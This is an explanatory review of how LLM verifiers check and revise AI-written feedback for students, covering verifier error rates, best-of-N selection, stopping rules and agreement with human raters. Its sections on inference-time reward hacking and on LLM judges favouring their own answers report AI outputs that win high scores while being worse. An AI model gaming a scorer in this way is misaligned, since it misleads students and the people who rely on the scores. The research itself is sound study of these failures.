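The system could instead regenerate each rejected draft. If every new draft has the same 70% chance of being good, then 56 of every 68 accepted drafts (82%) are good, which is the verifier's precision. Allowing more tries doesn't change this share, because the same generator writes each new draft and the same verifier checks it.

More tries do give more people a comment. The pass rate is 0.68, so one try produces an accepted draft in 68% of cases and two tries in 1 − 0.32² = 90%. With no cap, the average number of tries is 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the share of all cases that end with a good accepted draft after N tries, which in the example is:

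```
S = 0.82 × (1 − 0.32^N)
```

It gives 0.56 after one try and 0.74 after two, and it never passes 0.82.

Regenerating works better than revising here because a new draft has a 70% chance of being good, while a rejected draft has only a 52% chance after revision. With a damage rate of 0.2, revision would do better only if the repair rate exceeded 0.62.

A stricter threshold can raise the 82% ceiling. If it passes half of the good drafts and a tenth of the bad ones, 92% of accepted drafts are good, but the pass rate falls to 38% and the average number of tries rises to 2.6. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the accuracy achievable with a lot of compute depends on how the verifier behaves at its strictest thresholds, which trials with little compute reveal almost nothing about. On one arithmetic word problem, several verifiers gave nearly the same accuracy when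 choosing among up to three answers, but their accuracies diverged as the number of answers grew. A designer therefore can't predict from a pilot with two tries per comment what ten would achieve.

#### Hard cases

The constant 82% depends on every case being equally hard, which is rarely true. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B solved the average competition mathematics problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

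In the extreme version of the example, the generator always writes a good comment for 70 students and always writes a bad one for the other 30. The verifier's error rates stay the same.

| Try | Good drafts accepted | Bad drafts accepted | Good share on this try | Good share so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56 | 12 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 61% | 78% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 34% | 75% |

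With unlimited tries, the verifier eventually accepts a comment for everyone, so the share of good comments returns to 70%, the same as with no verifier. The third try is already more likely to produce a false acceptance than a good comment.

Experiments on other tasks found this pattern. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck mathematics answers that a verifier had accepted, and the share of wrong answers was higher for problems that had needed more attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used ordinary unit tests to accept or reject code, then ran more thorough tests on the accepted programs and found that those from weaker models were wrong more often. When they assigned a penalty to each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for the attempts. When the penalty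 was high enough, it was sometimes best not to use a weak model at all.

The same trade-off applies to feedback, where a false comment may do more harm than a good one does good. On the first try in the table, sending the accepted drafts is worthwhile if a bad comment does less than 4.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. On the third try, the limit is about half that.

#### Asking the verifier again

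Majority voting, like averaging scores, removes only random mistakes. With the example's rates and three independent votes, the share of accepted drafts that are good would rise from 82% to about 86%.

But Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were accepted as correct by at least six of eight LLM judges. When errors repeat across checks like this, majority voting can make the accepted drafts worse. Suppose half of the bad drafts pass each check with probability 0.8 and the other half never pass, so the false-acceptance rate is still 0.4. Suppose also that the verifier always gives the same verdict on a given good draft. Three votes raise false acceptance to 0.45 and leave the pass rate for good drafts at 0.8. The share of accepted drafts that are good falls to 81%, or to 79% with very many votes.

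Iyengar's general condition is that voting lowers precision when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, so a designer would need labelled examples to know whether it holds for their task.

### Choosing the highest-scoring draft

A system can also write several drafts and send the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. The winning score is usually too high. Suppose five drafts all deserve a 3.5 and the verifier's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the five scores would average about 4.1. The winning draft would usually pass a threshold of 4, although no draft deserved to pass. With ten drafts, the highest score would average about 4.3.

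*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The inflated score matters mainly when the system compares it with a threshold or reports it as evidence of quality.

With enough candidates, the selected response can get worse. Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns in true quality as the number of candidates grows: it can keep rising, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall from the start. To produce the second pattern, they took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the score equal to true quality, except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. True quality rose, then fell as best-of-N selected these misleading responses more often. Even when only the top 5% were misleading, a less greedy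 selection method gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N once there were about 50 candidates.

The less greedy method, soft best-of-N, picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm sets how greedy the selection is, using a sample of responses that have both the verifier's scores and true ratings. To use it for feedback, people would first have to rate a sample of comments. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots and found that it helped only modestly and that no single setting worked best for every type of verifier error.

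Dorner and colleagues show that when answers are simply right or wrong, adding candidates can lower accuracy only if some higher range of scores contains a smaller proportion of right answers than a lower range does. (This means the verifier's ROC curve, which plots true acceptances against false ones at every threshold, isn't concave.) Khalaf and colleagues built this kind of flaw into their experiment. It could also arise naturally if the verifier gives its highest scores to polished comments that contain false statements. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a test called PRM-BiasBench, in which fluent but corrupted reasoning steps could keep high scores.

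A feedback loop capped at three or five rounds has few drafts to choose from, so the overstated score is probably a bigger problem for it than a collapse that takes dozens of candidates to appear. But revised drafts aren't random samples, and critiques could steer the generator towards misleadingly high scores much faster than chance would.

### How the pass rate can rise while quality falls

The share of drafts that pass is the number a system can easily see. It combines true acceptances and false ones:

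```
A = (1 − ρ1)Q + ρ0(1 − Q) = ρ0 + J·Q
```

The pass rate for the first drafts in the example is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.68. If revising every draft lowers the share of good drafts to 0.65, the pass rate falls to 0.66. As long as the error rates stay fixed and J is above zero, the pass rate moves in the same direction as true quality.

Now suppose that revision also makes bad drafts more convincing, raising false acceptance from 0.4 to 0.5. The pass rate becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.695, up from 0.68, even though the share of good drafts has fallen from 0.70 to 0.65. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* also mentions low discrimination as a possible cause, but under its formula low discrimination only makes the pass rate less sensitive to the share of good drafts. The two move in opposite directions only if the error rates drift.

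A plausible reason for such a drift is that, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a wrong assumption can survive several rounds of revision while the wording around it improves. The generator might add a quotation, an explanation and a next step to a comment that still misjudges the student's answer. The comment would then look better on most of the rubric.

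*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* traces one case. The first answer to a word problem, 75 dollars, was correct, but the verifier accepted it in only four of eight votes. The reviser, which had received an altered copy of the problem with "every 10 minutes" changed to "every 17 minutes", then changed the answer to 40 dollars. The verifier had the original problem, yet it accepted the new answer in six of eight votes.

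### VRR-Stop and VRR-Guard

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* proposes VRR-Stop, a method that estimates the chance that the current draft is good and revises only if that chance is below b*. It collects eight accept-or-reject votes on each draft and updates its estimate with Bayes' rule. In the running example, a first draft that gets five accept votes out of eight has a 73% chance of being good. This is above the 60% threshold, so the system sends the draft. With four accept votes, the chance is 32%, so the system revises it.

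The right decision depends on the reviser as well as the votes. If the damage rate were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the break-even point would rise to 86%, and the draft with five votes would go back for revision. The verifier's error rates affect how accurately the system can place a draft above or below the break-even point, but they don't change the break-even point itself.

VRR-Stop has to estimate all four rates beforehand. It infers the verifier's error rates from repeated votes without labels, by assuming that drafts form two groups with different acceptance rates. It estimates the repair and damage rates from up to 300 drafts with correct labels before and after revision. The estimates only need to be accurate enough to put the draft on the right side of the break-even point.

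When the verifier can barely distinguish good drafts from bad ones, *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* recommends a fallback called VRR-Guard, which keeps the current best draft unless a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. A first draft with four or more votes can therefore never be replaced, so VRR-Guard behaves much like a system with no revision.

The table gives the share of correct final answers. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BFCL tests whether models call software tools correctly.

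| Task and generator | First draft | Five forced revisions | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Qwen 3B, favourable | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 3B, stress | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B, stress | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B, stress | 0.507 | 0.047 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B, stress | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |
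| MATH-500, Qwen Math 7B | 0.798 | 0.150 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| BFCL single call, Qwen 7B | 0.812 | 0.372 | 0.782 | 0.810 |

In the favourable case, revision repaired 42% of wrong answers and damaged only 2% of right ones in the first round. The starting accuracy was well below the break-even point of 0.954, so revision helped. In the stress case with the same model, revision damaged 79% of right answers and the break-even point was 0.289.

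The experimenters caused much of that damage on purpose. In the stress cases, they changed numbers or conditions in the reviser's copy of the problem while the verifier kept the original. A feedback system could have a similar fault if, for example, the generator had an outdated marking scheme, but this is not the normal case. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and every task had answers that a program could check. The verifier was the same model as the generator except on MATH-500. The results therefore give little evidence of how much damage a strong generator and a strong, separate verifier would do to written feedback.

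The score fell to 0.116 partly because the loop revised every answer five times, whatever the verifier decided. A loop that stopped as soon as most votes accepted the answer, as an ordinary feedback loop would, scored 0.690, close to the 0.700 for no revision. Requiring at least 85% of the votes lowered the score to 0.562, because the stricter rule sent more correct answers back for revision.

In the stress case, VRR-Stop beat forcing five revisions by 60.6 percentage points, but beat sending the first answer by only 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain ran from −0.4 to 4.8 points, so it may be zero. VRR-Stop also beat a version that used the true rates, which scored 0.694. VRR-Stop's estimates understated false acceptance, which probably helped by making it stop earlier.

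With Llama, bad estimates had the opposite effect. The verifier's discrimination was only 0.03, and VRR-Stop estimated its false-rejection rate as 0.08 when the true rate was 0.61. VRR-Stop therefore treated rejections as strong evidence that answers were wrong, revised right answers and ended with a score of 0.223. More data made the estimate worse, because the votes on right and wrong answers looked almost the same. VRR-Guard scored 0.793 on the same answers, slightly below the 0.803 for sending the first answers unrevised.

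### Which assumptions fail for written feedback

The model classes each draft as either good or bad, which suits an arithmetic problem with one right answer better than a feedback comment. In the physics example, the first draft was too vague and the first revision misquoted the student. Both are classed as bad, so the revision counts as no change, although only the revision could mislead the student. A designer could estimate separate rates for accuracy, clarity and specificity, but one revision affects all three at once. A single break-even point can't show whether a gain in specificity is worth a small risk to accuracy.

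The independence assumption probably fails too. VRR-Stop treats eight votes on a draft as eight separate pieces of evidence. If the verifier makes systematic errors about ordinal variables, it may approve the same false explanation eight times, and the system's confidence will be much higher than the votes justify. Consecutive drafts aren't independent either, since a revision usually keeps most of the old text.

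The rates also change from round to round. In the favourable word-problem test, the repair rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, presumably because the easy errors were fixed first. With the first-round rates for every round, the equation predicts an accuracy of about 0.94 after five rounds, but the actual accuracy was 0.875. In the stress case, it predicts about 0.29, but the actual accuracy was 0.116. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that DeepSeek gained little after the first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third. Its explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but those errors are harder to fix.

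Even a small change to the prompt can shift the rates. Reitich gave a model 357 working programs to revise, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from a second model, it broke 100. A critique is also material from a second model, so a designer should measure the damage rate again after changing the verifier or the rubric. The repair rate probably falls in later rounds for feedback too, because adding a missing next step is easier than correcting a misreading of the student's work. If so, using first-round rates to predict later rounds would overstate how useful those rounds are.

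## Agreement studies: verifier scores compared with human ratings of feedback

To estimate a verifier's error rates, a designer needs drafts whose quality is already known. Arithmetic drafts can be checked against an answer key. For feedback, researchers usually rely on human judgement instead. They have people and a verifier score the same comments, then measure how closely the scores match.

### What kappa adds to raw agreement

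Researchers normally begin with a rubric and a small practice batch of feedback comments. Two or more people score the batch separately, compare results and clarify the rubric wherever they read it differently. They then score the main set, and the verifier scores the same comments without seeing their scores.

The simplest result is raw agreement, the share of scores that match. Like overall accuracy, it can be misleadingly high when most comments are good, because two raters who both give mostly top marks will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

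```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here, p_o is the observed agreement between the two raters, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater's scores were separately shuffled among the comments.

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng et al., 2025) compared LLM verifiers with human coders. On content quality, a group of criteria that includes clarity and specificity, prompted verifiers matched about 61% of the human labels on average, compared with 66% for the human coders. Average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.02 for the verifiers and 0.485 for the coders. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 60% agreement for the verifiers and about 34% for the coders.

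One version of GPT-4.1 in the same study matched 67.5% of the content-quality labels, more than the human coders did, but its kappa was exactly 0. Its other results match those of a verifier that gives every comment the same score on every criterion.

Several studies use a weighted kappa that counts a difference of two levels four times as heavily as a difference of one. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two raters. These measures give different values, so comparing a verifier with the human raters in its own study is safer than comparing it with a verifier from another study.

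### DeanLLM's results by type of criterion

Qian and colleagues first posted their study in August 2025 as "Dean of LLM Tutors". They designed DeanLLM to review a tutor model's feedback before a student sees it. Its 16-part rubric has three groups of criteria:

- Six content-quality criteria, scored from 0 to 2, cover alignment with the assignment's goals, specificity, motivating tone, strengths, weaknesses and clarity.
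- Seven yes/no criteria for educational effectiveness record what kind of feedback the comment gives, such as whether it suggests a next step or discusses how the student worked.
- Three yes/no criteria check for hallucinations that contradict the student's work or the assignment, another part of the comment, or known facts.

Eight tutor models wrote 200 comments on computer science assignments. To protect students' privacy, the assignments and student submissions were synthetic versions of real coursework. Three researchers independently labelled 16 comments, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.637, discussed their disagreements and divided the rest among themselves. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and o3-pro) then acted as verifiers, first with only the rubric and then with scored examples in the prompt. Adding the examples barely changed the average overall kappa, which was 0.604 without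 them and 0.603 with them.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which means training it further, on 100 comments with human labels. The table gives kappas.

| Criteria | Prompted verifiers, average | Best prompted verifier | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | Human coders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content quality | 0.02 | 0.077 (o4-mini) | 0.315 | 0.485 |
| Educational effectiveness | 0.49 | 0.517 (GPT-4.1) | 0.457 | 0.464 |
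| Hallucinations | 0.24 | 0.430 (o3-pro) | 0.362 | 0.704 |
| All labels together | 0.60 | 0.622 (o4-mini) | 0.686 | 0.655 |

The rows for the three separate groups are more informative for a feedback loop than the last row, which covers the whole rubric. In the separate rows, the fine-tuned verifier does as well as a person only on educational effectiveness, where plain prompting had already done as well. In the last row it scores slightly better than a person, but its overall kappa is higher than its kappa in any of the three groups, and the same is true of the prompted verifiers. This is probably because the groups have different typical labels. A verifier can match many labels across the whole rubric by predicting few hallucinations and high content scores, even if it can't tell a good comment from a bad one.

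Those criteria mostly measure whether something, such as a next step, is present in the text, while content quality also measures how good it is. Fine-tuning helped most on content quality, raising GPT-4.1's kappa from 0.013 to 0.315, so a hundred labelled comments may help more than a longer prompt. Training on 45 comments with the coders' written explanations didn't help and produced the verifier that gave every comment the same content-quality scores. Training on both kinds of example gave the same result on content quality and reduced accuracy on hallucinations to 50.7%.

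The hallucination results are hard to interpret because the coders could see labels and explanations from o3 and o3-pro while choosing their own labels. Those two models were also tested as verifiers and had the highest kappas of the prompted models on hallucinations, from 0.300 to 0.430, while GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored below 0.15. Some of that lead may be real, since o3 and o3-pro are strong reasoning models, but the coders may also have adopted some of their mistakes. The human figures are also uncertain because they come from only the 16 practice comments.

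Qian and colleagues describe a loop in which DeanLLM rejects poor feedback and the tutor model regenerates it, but they didn't run the loop. Each tutor model wrote its comment once and never received the verifier's scores. The study therefore can't show whether acting on the scores would have improved the feedback.

### When almost every draft gets full marks

After choosing the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 as the verifier, Qian and colleagues used it to score 2,000 comments from ten tutor models. Average content quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 99.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 99.21 for o3 and 99.12 for GPT-4.1. The lowest average was 91.08.

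A comment can earn 12 points across the six content criteria. An average of 99.38 means that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about one point for every 13 comments. Even a threshold requiring full marks would have rejected at most about 7% of its drafts, and a more typical threshold would have rejected almost none.

The clarity criterion is a large part of the problem. Current models rarely write an unclear sentence, so clarity scores hardly vary. In the human-labelled set, their correlation with the rest of the content-quality scores was only 0.10. The criterion can still catch an occasional failure, but it gives the generator little to improve.

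The feedback was further from perfect than the verifier's scores suggest. A verifier that always gives the same score matches 67.5% of the human labels, so the other 32.5% must differ from the most common label. Even if the most common label was the top score and all the others were only one level lower, the human labels would average about 84 out of 100. The labeled comments came from eight of the same ten tutor models, so much of the reason for the near-perfect scores seems to be that the verifier is lenient. A threshold on its scores would have missed room for improvement that people saw.

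Clarity is easier to study in feedback that varies more in clarity. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score what surgeons said to trainees during operations. On clarity, GPT-4o's weighted kappa with the average of two human raters was 0.75, while the raters' kappa with each other was 0.67. The comparison used only 30 comments, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.75 ran from 0.49 to 0.92. Still, the result suggests that a model can judge clarity when some of the comments are unclear.

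The hallucination checks had no such ceiling for weaker generators. DeanLLM flagged 19.5% of the comments from GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, and 0.5% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A threshold on accuracy would therefore be far more useful than one on content quality, but only if the verifier flags the right comments.

### Agreement on tone, specificity and guidance

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement for each of five scoring criteria. Students in an introductory programming course had explained short pieces of code in plain English. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments on these explanations, and OpenAI's o1 wrote another 90. Three researchers scored all 360 comments from 0 to 2 on each criterion without knowing who wrote them, and o1 scored them with the same rubric. The table shows weighted kappa, averaged across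 pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Raw agreement between people | Kappa between people | Raw agreement, o1 and people | Kappa, o1 and people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledges what is right | 75% | 0.55 | 58% | 0.34 |
| Identifies a real problem | 69% | 0.45 | 57% | 0.22 |
| Gives useful guidance | 81% | 0.56 | 64% | 0.34 |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 78% | 0.71 | 75% | 0.57 |
| Sounds conversational | 93% | 0.32 | 93% | 0.28 |

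Conversational tone has the highest raw agreement but nearly the lowest kappa, at 0.28. Almost every comment got a 2, so chance agreement was very high and a few disagreements were enough to lower kappa. This is a weakness of both kappa and the criterion. The comments varied too little in tone to show whether o1 was good or bad at judging it.

The gap between o1 and the human raters was widest on whether a comment identifies a real problem. To judge this, a rater has to work out what is wrong with the student's explanation and then check whether the comment mentions it. The gap was narrower on whether a comment reveals the answer, which is easier to check because the prompt included example answers for comparison.

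Some of the gap may come from a difference in calibration. The researchers went through three rounds of it, with 20 comments in each, while o1 received only the finished rubric. o1 also favored its own comments, scoring them higher than people did and the teaching assistants' comments lower. Self-preference can't explain the whole gap, because o1 rated two of the assistants about equally, while people gave one an average of 9.63 out of 10 and the other 7.03.

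Chen and colleagues found that a 0 on any single criterion made a comment unacceptable, while the difference between a 1 and a 2 often mattered little. This supports setting a minimum score for each criterion, and it means a verifier's ability to identify 0s matters more than its average agreement with human ratings.

Peer reviews provide a better test of specificity because human reviewers vary a lot in how precise they are. In *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) had three people score 1,430 criticisms from reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave GPT-4o 25 scored examples in its prompt and compared its scores with theirs on the criticisms that at least two of the three people had scored the same.

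| Criterion | Kappa between people | Kappa, GPT-4o and people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actionability | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Grounding and specificity | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Verifiability | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Overall helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o agreed with people on specificity as well as they agreed with each other, but people agreed less on specificity than on any other criterion. One reason may be that it covers both whether a comment points to a particular part of the paper and whether it explains what is wrong there. A designer could split these into two criteria. The gap between GPT-4o's agreement with people and their agreement with each other was largest for verifiability, which is whether the reviewer backs up a claim with evidence or reasoning. These figures are also higher because they exclude comments on which all three people disagreed. With those comments included, the people's kappa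 for specificity was 0.44.

A much smaller model can reach similar agreement with human scores after training. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) used a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters from Sadallah and colleagues' project. The model's kappa with human scores was 0.51 for actionability and 0.53 for grounding.

Warmth seems easier for models to judge than usefulness. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), an LLM and eight people with experience tutoring mathematics scored tutors' responses. The rank correlation between the LLM's scores and the human scores was 0.787 for how caring a response was and 0.541 for how useful it was. The correlation for the combined score was 0.707, which on its own would have hidden the weaker agreement on usefulness, the more important quality.

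### The BEA 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which more than 50 teams built systems to judge AI tutors' replies. Each item was a mathematics dialogue in which a student had made a mistake or become confused, followed by a reply from one of seven LLMs or a human tutor. The systems labelled each reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on four criteria. On a sample that all six organisers labelled, their agreement was 0.64 (Fleiss' kappa).

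On some criteria, most replies deserved a "yes", so the organisers also reported the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The fourth column in the table shows how much of the gap between that accuracy and 100% the most accurate system closed. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight, however rare it is.

| Criterion | Always the most common label | Best accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Best macro F1 |
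| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies the mistake | 73.6% | 88.0% | 54% | 0.72 |
| Locates the mistake | 58.1% | 76.8% | 45% | 0.60 |
| Provides guidance | 53.1% | 70.5% | 37% | 0.58 |
| Makes the next step clear | 49.2% | 75.6% | 52% | 0.71 |

The systems were nearly equal at judging whether a reply identified the mistake and whether it made the next step clear, after adjusting for how often the most common label occurred. Their raw accuracy was much higher for identifying the mistake. Guidance was the hardest to judge by every measure, probably because a good hint can take many forms and a rater has to decide whether it would help the particular student.

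The middle label, "to some extent", caused many of the errors. When the organisers merged it with "yes", the best F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.92 for identifying the mistake and from 0.58 to 0.79 for guidance. Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three, which accounts for some of the rise. But three of the four replies that every team got wrong on these criteria had the human label "to some extent", and the choice of threshold determines how borderline drafts like these are classified.

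The systems' reliability also depended on which model wrote the reply. Their labels differed from the human labels for 18% of replies from the small model Phi-3, 20% from GPT-4 and 42% from Llama-3.1-8B. Designers who switch generators should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again.

The winning systems were clearly better than earlier judges. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024), which introduced the labelling scheme, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus2, a model built for evaluation. The two models' scores mostly correlated negatively with the human labels. But the teams in the shared task had 2,476 labelled replies to train on or use in designing prompts, and a school setting up a feedback loop is unlikely to have that many.

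### Accuracy, where verifiers accept too much

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on accuracy. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models judged whether each comment was valid. A comment was invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Labelling the comments from five of those six took an estimated 200 hours.

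Most verifiers recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

If the verifier passed 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones, then out of 1,000 such comments it would pass 888 of the 925 valid ones and 56 of the 75 invalid ones. It would agree with the experts 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. The share of valid comments would rise from 92.5% overall to 94% among those that passed. About two-thirds of the comments it sent back for revision would already have been valid.

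Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest verifier, catching 53.5% of the invalid comments but wrongly rejecting 16.2% of the valid ones. Of the same 1,000 comments, it would send back about 150 valid ones for revision in order to catch 40 invalid ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often revision makes a valid comment worse, which the study didn't measure.

Combining the verifiers helped only a little, because they missed many of the same invalid comments. A majority vote among all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment when at least four verifiers objected caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones.

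Jain and colleagues had more success estimating a generator's overall quality. They used human labels for five generators to estimate each verifier's error rates, then corrected for those rates when judging another generator. The resulting estimate was within 1.2 percentage points of that generator's true share of valid comments. The method assumes that a verifier's error rates stay the same across generators, which the shared task results give some reason to doubt. It also corrects only the average, so it doesn't identify which comments a feedback loop should reject.

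These verifiers date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may catch more bad comments. To find out, a designer should include enough of them in the test set to measure false acceptance separately.

### How much people agree with each other

When a verifier and a person disagree, the person may be wrong. Chen and colleagues' raters agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.45 on whether a comment identified a real problem, even after three rounds of practice. If human scores contain random errors, a verifier that always gave the correct score would still disagree with people fairly often. Under standard test theory, its expected correlation with one person is the square root of the correlation between two people. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation when raters give similar average scores, so a perfect verifier might reach about √0.45 ≈ 0.67 on that criterion. Agreement between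 people is therefore a useful benchmark, but a good verifier can exceed it.

Human raters can also share a bias. In the DeanLLM data, comments that human coders scored high on one criterion tended to score high on others. Qian and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, where a general impression affects every judgement. The fine-tuned verifier's scores on different criteria were almost unrelated, which they see as an advantage for catching hallucinations in pleasant, fluent comments. The weak correlations may partly be a ceiling effect, though, since scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly.

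Sometimes human raters agree so little with each other that comparing a model's scores with theirs is almost meaningless. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Scarlatos and colleagues in which two people's rubric scores for tutoring messages correlated at 0.15. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.27 on average, which is higher but doesn't show that GPT-4o was a good judge.

Detailed definitions can greatly improve agreement. For *EduFair-Bench* (2026), three annotators held four rounds of workshops to refine rules for judging AI tutors. One rule counts a student who hesitates between a right and a wrong answer as having made a mistake. Krippendorff's alpha between the annotators was 0.81 for whether a tutor's message was actionable, and the LLM judge's agreement with them was 0.79. Both figures were 1.00 for whether the tone was suitable. However, the annotators had refined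 the rules using disagreements on the same 180 messages, so agreement on new conversations would probably be lower.

All these studies treat experts or trained raters as the standard, but students may see the feedback differently. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, used ratings that 321 first-year high-school students in Japan had given LLM-written feedback on their biology answers, for qualities such as ease of understanding. Six models predicted the average ratings for six styles of feedback on six criteria. When the models had no information about the students, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.06 for a small Qwen model to 0.64 for GPT-5.

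Predicting how an individual student would rate feedback was much harder. Correlations were around 0.1 for many models, and the highest was 0.479, for Gemini 3.5 Flash when it was given the student's personality profile and six of their other ratings. The models also tended to overrate feedback that was very detailed or full of symbols. If a verifier with this bias guided repeated revisions, each round could add more detail even after students no longer found the comment easy to read.

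Kocielnik and colleagues also looked at what surgical trainees did after hearing the feedback. Trainees were more likely to change what they were doing after comments that GPT-4o had scored high on actionability or timeliness. GPT-4o's clarity scores agreed well with the human ratings but had no significant link to whether trainees changed what they were doing.

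## Experiments on using a different model as the verifier

The LLMs that checked feedback on Python programs agreed with human experts most of the time but still passed most of the bad drafts. Using a different model from the generator as the verifier might catch more of them, because a model may score its own writing too high. It may also repeat its own mistakes. A model that confuses ordinal and nominal variables when it writes a comment will probably confuse them again when it checks the comment.

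A different model may be worse at judging the work, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Experiments often change the context, the model and its strength at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. This matters to a designer because a fresh call to the same model is easier to set up than a second model, and a stronger model costs more.

### Whether models favour their own writing

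Self-preference is a model's tendency to judge its own output more favourably than it deserves. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that LLMs preferred their own news summaries, and that this preference was linked to how well they recognised their own text. Early tests like this one didn't establish which text was better, so some of the preference may have been justified.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using mathematics, coding and factual questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Much of the self-preference was justified. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was right and the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose that answer 86% of the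 time. Both figures can be high because the model was rarely wrong. The 86% matters more for a feedback loop, since the verifier's main job is to catch bad drafts.

That number might not reflect favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to recognise a right answer to it, whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% chance of being the better answer, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference of about 20 percentage points counts as self-preference, and it comes from just 20 questions.

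Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and 44% of the experiments showed either no self-preference or the opposite. When they repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. This result depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, especially in larger Qwen models and on tasks such as following instructions.

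These results don't show that the generator makes a good verifier. If a model approves a false comment because it doesn't know the subject, the student still receives the false comment. But the results do change how to fix this, because another model with the same gap in its knowledge would make the same error. The system needs either a verifier that can answer the question or a reference answer for the verifier to use.

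#### Preference for the same family

Models from the same family, such as the Llama or Qwen series, may also favour each other's answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families judge pairs of answers to general prompts, without any model judging its own. By the simplest measure of bias, Qwen judges chose their own family's answers 16 percentage points more often than other families' answers, while Yi judges showed almost no preference. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so this measure mostly reflected the quality of the answers.

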